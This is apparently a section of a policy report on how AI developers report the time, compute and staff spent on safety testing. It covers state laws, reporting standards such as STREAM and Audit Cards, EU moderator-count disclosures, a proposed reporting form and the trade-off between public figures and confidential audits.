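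California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a report with each new model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. This last item is the closest the law comes to requiring an effort figure, though a company could presumably satisfy it by naming two organisations without giving their hours. Companies can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger the public, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. None of these duties specifies an amount of testing or requires companies to measure how much they do.

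New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep records of their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. Those records would have included the methods and results but not necessarily the hours spent on testing. The governor and legislature later agreed on amendments that brought the act close to California's SB 53, so it is unlikely to produce effort figures that SB 53 does not.

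Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits. An auditor can look at timesheets and invoices that a company would never publish, but whether it does depends on the scope of the audit. If the audit only checks that a company followed its own safety policy, the auditor needs to check the hours spent on safety only if the policy promised a certain number.

Few other rules cover resources. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 21 regulations, standards and company policies that predate SB 53. Only two called on evaluators to report their access and resources: the AI Act together with a draft of its code, and an international report with no legal force. None of the six company policies did.

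### Effort in the reporting proposals

Researchers have proposed several standards that are more specific than the laws. The most detailed is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed with feedback from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. A report earns half a point on a criterion for meeting a stated minimum and a full point for adding further detail. Four of the criteria ask for time or resource limits:

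| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around safeguards | Whether testers tried to bypass them | How rigorous the attempts were, for example in time spent |
| Drawing out the model's abilities | The methods used | Resource limits, such as maximum running time or tokens |
| Human comparison group | Time allowed for the test | Time actually spent on a typical question |
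| Weighing the results | Some statement of how long the safety team had before release | A rough figure in dates, days or full-time-equivalent work |

The fourth criterion covers the work of interpreting results, which an access window leaves out. A team could test a model for a month and then have only an afternoon to decide what the results meant. In STREAM's sample text, a fictional developer finishes its tests on 23 December, discusses the results for two weeks in January, and releases the model on 25 January.

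Other sample texts show that working time can be reported in a few words. One describes an internal red team that developed ways around the safeguards "over 6 weeks (240 person-hours in total)". One full-time person would work 240 hours in six weeks, but without the number in brackets, a reader might imagine a whole team working full-time. Another sample reports six full-time researchers working for eight weeks, 120 person-hours from outside red teamers and 40 hours of expert advice. If the researchers worked 40 hours a week, the total is 2,080 person-hours.

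A resource limit is harder to turn into a total. Suppose a test has 48 questions, the model may take up to 120 seconds per answer, and the evaluators collect five answers per question in each of ten runs. The model then writes 2,400 answers, which take at most 80 hours in total. A reader cannot calculate that total if the developer publishes only the 120-second limit.

The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks. It leaves out red teaming and experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, where the hours spent matter most. McCaslin and colleagues also say that it grades the reporting, not the testing. A developer that spent two hours trying to bypass its own safeguards could earn full credit for saying so, although readers would then know how weak the attempt was.

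Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports that predate it, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They combined some criteria that are alternatives to each other, which left 23 to check. Eight of these were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven. For any single test, the Gemini report met no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria, even partly, while the other two reports reached 11.

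One of the seven unmet criteria was a full account of how testers drew out a model's abilities, including resource limits. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have left out details for fear of helping attackers or revealing commercially valuable information. The researchers chose three of the most detailed reports available, so most others at the time would probably have done worse. Their judgements were partly subjective, but they sent them to the companies for comment before finishing.

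Audit Cards is a checklist for any kind of evaluation, including red teaming. Its questions about effort are more direct: how much computing power and time the evaluators had, how many people took part, and how much of their time each person gave. It also asks whether the resources were enough for all the planned tests. Answering that question for Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra would let readers find out which tests Apollo had to drop.

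Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 from 0 to 2 on each part of the checklist. For access and resources, seven reports scored 1 and thirteen scored 0, so none was comprehensive. The average of 0.35 was the second lowest of the nine parts, above only the part on conflicts of interest and how evaluators were chosen. Experts interviewed for the project warned that evaluators find it hard to measure resources, including time, when the work is chaotic. Several wanted timeframes agreed before testing began, which would make the time easier to record.

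Broader proposals contain less about effort. Bommasani and colleagues proposed Foundation Model Transparency Reports in 2024, drawing on the reports that social media companies publish. In McCaslin and colleagues' summary, developers would report the methods and results of internal and outside evaluations. But the proposal takes its contents from the 100 indicators of the transparency index, none of which covers testers' hours or safety spending.

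*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes software that collects published test results and builds a standard record for each one, because people seldom fill in new forms by hand. Its framework, drawn from a review of 52 papers, covers a test from design to publication but has no heading for staff time or money. Software cannot collect unpublished staff hours, so someone inside the company would have to supply them.

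The results also suggest that a voluntary standard for reporting effort would work poorly. Ghosh and colleagues collected more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside party had reported the same result, the outside reports included 16.6% of these settings and the developers' reports included none. Testing software usually logs such settings automatically. Hours are harder to record and more sensitive, so developers would probably omit them even more often.

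### Moderator numbers under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to publish a safety staffing figure. They must report every six months how many people they assign to content moderation, broken down by the official languages of the member states, and describe the moderators' qualifications, training and support. Moderators do different work from red teamers, but the reporting problem is similar because both groups include many contractors and do work that outsiders cannot see.

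The first reports, in autumn 2023, listed 16,974 moderators at YouTube, 6,125 at TikTok and 2,294 at X. The breakdown by language was more informative than the totals. X reported 81 moderators for German and 52 for French, but two for Italian and one each for Dutch and Polish. One person can't cover a language around the clock, so even someone who distrusted the exact numbers could see that X had little human moderation in Dutch.

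Comparisons between platforms were less reliable. YouTube had 7.4 times as many moderators as X, but it also had about 417 million monthly users in the EU, compared with a little over 110 million for X. YouTube therefore had roughly one moderator for every 25,000 users and X had one for every 49,000, a difference of about a factor of two. Even this ratio is doubtful, because X said its moderators did not work only on EU matters, while the user count covers only the EU. X also listed all 2,294 people under English and some of them again under other languages, so adding up the languages gives more people than X employed.

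Changes within one company were easier to use. In May 2024 the Commission asked X to explain why its latest report showed almost 20% fewer moderators than its first, and why its moderation covered seven EU languages instead of eleven. The figures gave the Commission a specific reason to ask, which it would not have had if X had only called its moderation "rigorous". They did not prove that moderation had become worse, since better software could have replaced some of the work.

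The Commission later adopted a common template for the reports. Platforms had to start collecting data for it in July 2025, almost two years after the first reports. This suggests that AI regulators can require figures before they have a perfect definition, but should expect the first few years of data to be hard to compare across companies.

### A short form for effort figures

The form below combines these rules and proposals with the requirements for a readable effort figure. No regulator or developer has adopted it. A company would complete one form for each testing campaign or safety programme. The last column uses OpenAI's published estimate for the automated red teaming of GPT-6 Astra.

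| Field | What the developer enters | Astra's automated red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | A number or a range | 200,000 |
| Unit | Person-hours, days of access, GPU-hours or money | A100e GPU-hours |
| Accounting boundary | Work and people included and excluded | Partly complete: one measured portion, counting only the tested model's computing |
| Period | First and last day of the work | Empty |
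| Model version | The versions tested, and whether one was the release version | Partly complete: Astra, with no version given |
| Internal or external | Who did the work | Internal |
| Denominator | The total that the figure is part of | Empty |
| Method of estimate | Logs, timesheets, invoices or judgement | Empty |
| Change since the last report | The earlier figure, recalculated on the same boundary | Empty |

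OpenAI's disclosure fills three fields, partly fills two and leaves four empty. The most serious gap is in the accounting boundary. OpenAI's earlier figure for GPT-5.6 cannot fill the last field because it may cover different work.

A complete entry could fit in a paragraph. Suppose that the measured portion was 40% of the campaign and that the tested model used half of the computing. The full campaign would then have taken 1,000,000 A100e GPU-hours. OpenAI could add that the work ran from 1 July to 28 August, covered two named versions of the model, and made up 0.5% of the computing used to develop and test Astra. It could also say that the total came from computing logs and that the equivalent total for GPT-5.6 was 800,000, so readers could see that effort had risen by a quarter. These numbers are invented.

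Some fields would be harder to complete for staff time than for computer use, because salaried staff may not log their hours by task. The form should therefore accept a range based on managers' estimates, such as 300 to 500 person-hours. It should also accept "not measured" as an answer, because readers can't tell whether a blank field means that the company did no work, did not measure it or preferred not to publish it.

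The denominator needs to match the scope of the campaign. It could be all the computing or staff time spent developing a model if the campaign covers one release, or the whole company's if it is a company-wide programme. A developer that considers its total computing secret could publish only the percentage, but readers would then be unable to check the calculation.

Readers should not add up all the forms a company publishes. The cost of a shared tool such as GPT-Red belongs on a programme form, and the form for each release should refer to it. The same applies when a developer reuses a classifier or its test results.

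### Objections to a standard

People who try to meet a numerical target tend to find cheap ways to raise the number, an effect known as Goodhart's law. A developer that wanted to report 5,000 hours of red teaming could pay skilled testers $150 an hour, for a total of $750,000, or untrained people $20 an hour, for a total of $100,000. A required minimum would make this worse, because developers would have a reason to reach the minimum and stop.

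A carefully designed reporting form reduces this risk. If developers had to include the testers' qualifications when stating what the figure covers, readers could tell the cheap 5,000 hours from the expensive ones. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, similarly replaces vague questions, such as whether a report describes how developers made a test, with specific ones, such as what experience the question-writers had. Regulators could also require the figure without setting a target for it. A company could still hire qualified people and give them little to do, and readers would need to see the test results, or a check against a model with a known weakness, to notice.

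A low figure can also reflect good tools, so a standard could penalize companies for improving them. Suppose a new automated attacker breaks an older model in 100 GPU-hours and the previous attacker needed 400. On attacks of that kind, 200,000 hours with the new tool would be equivalent to 800,000 with the old one. The developer could publish this comparison in the field for changes since the last report. The adjustment is approximate, since a tool that finds old weaknesses quickly may be no faster at finding new ones. But a company could not demonstrate its efficiency without publishing its hours.

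A standard would burden small developers more than large ones. Staufer and colleagues accept that fuller reporting takes time that evaluators are already short of, especially at small organisations. If setting up the records took 40 hours, that would be about 0.7% of a year's work for a safety team of three and 0.01% for a team of 200. Filling in the form afterwards should take little work. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for all their criteria, and many took only a few sentences.

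Existing rules exempt smaller companies from some requirements. The EU's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and California requires fuller reports only from companies above the revenue threshold. A standard for effort could use the same limits and let smaller developers report in broad bands, such as under 100 hours, 100 to 1,000, and over 1,000. These bands would be too wide to compare similar companies, but they would still distinguish a weekend of testing from extensive testing.

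Security is a good reason to withhold some details but a weak reason to withhold totals. If a developer spent 3,000 hours attacking its safeguards against biological weapons and 40 hours attacking those against financial fraud, publishing both numbers would suggest to a criminal where to look first. Publishing only the combined total of 3,040 would not. But readers also need the breakdown to see which safeguards were tested less. OpenAI's total of 5,000 hours for GPT-5 is hard to interpret partly because OpenAI does not break down most of it by the dangers that testers were looking for.

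STREAM allows a developer to leave sensitive details out of the public report if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government safety institute, and that party confirms something relevant about them. In this example, the institute could confirm that no major danger had received less than an agreed number of hours, or report that one had. The developer could also publish the breakdown later, after replacing the safeguards. Neither option would let the public judge the split at release, when the information is most useful.

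### Public reports and confidential audits

Giving all the information to an auditor would avoid many of these difficulties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check developers' safety claims using information that companies do not publish. The auditors could see how a company allocates its computing power, read governance records and interview staff. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

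Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in these companies, because important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. Their argument is strong for effort figures because outsiders can rarely verify them. Auditors could compare reported hours with timesheets and contractors' invoices, or GPU-hours with a cluster's logs. They could also check how a company divided work that serves both safety and usefulness, and whether it counted the same tool twice.

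Confidential reporting also has weaknesses. The public has to trust the auditor, and the company being audited often pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving between an AI company and an auditing role, and they call for other ways of paying for audits. Customers cannot use a confidential figure to choose between two models, and researchers cannot use it to follow a company's effort over several years. If an auditor published only that a developer's testing resources were "adequate", readers would not know what the auditor considered enough.

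| | Public form | Confidential audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the figure | Anyone | The auditor, the company's leaders and sometimes a regulator |
| Detail | Totals and boundaries | Timesheets, invoices and computing logs |
| Check on accuracy | Consistency with other published figures | Comparison with the company's records |
| Comparison between companies | Possible if boundaries match | Possible only for an auditor or regulator that sees several companies |
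| Main weakness | Outsiders cannot verify the figure | Outsiders cannot see the figure |

The two methods work best together. The developer would publish the nine fields, and an auditor would check them and publish a short finding. The auditor might report that invoices and timesheets supported between 4,700 and 5,100 hours of work, compared with the 5,000 claimed. The developer would not have to publicly reveal its contractors, their pay or their methods. The Digital Services Act already combines public figures with outside checks. It requires very large platforms to publish their moderator numbers, pay for an independent audit every year and publish the auditor's report.

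The value of the auditor's finding would depend on how deeply the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception. The first level matches the best of current practice, while the top two are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the leading developers soon reach the second level, where auditors would see more private information and rely less on company statements. An auditor at the first level might only be able to confirm that a developer's figure matched a spreadsheet the developer had prepared. To confirm that people had worked the hours, the auditor would need to see the original records and talk to the testers.
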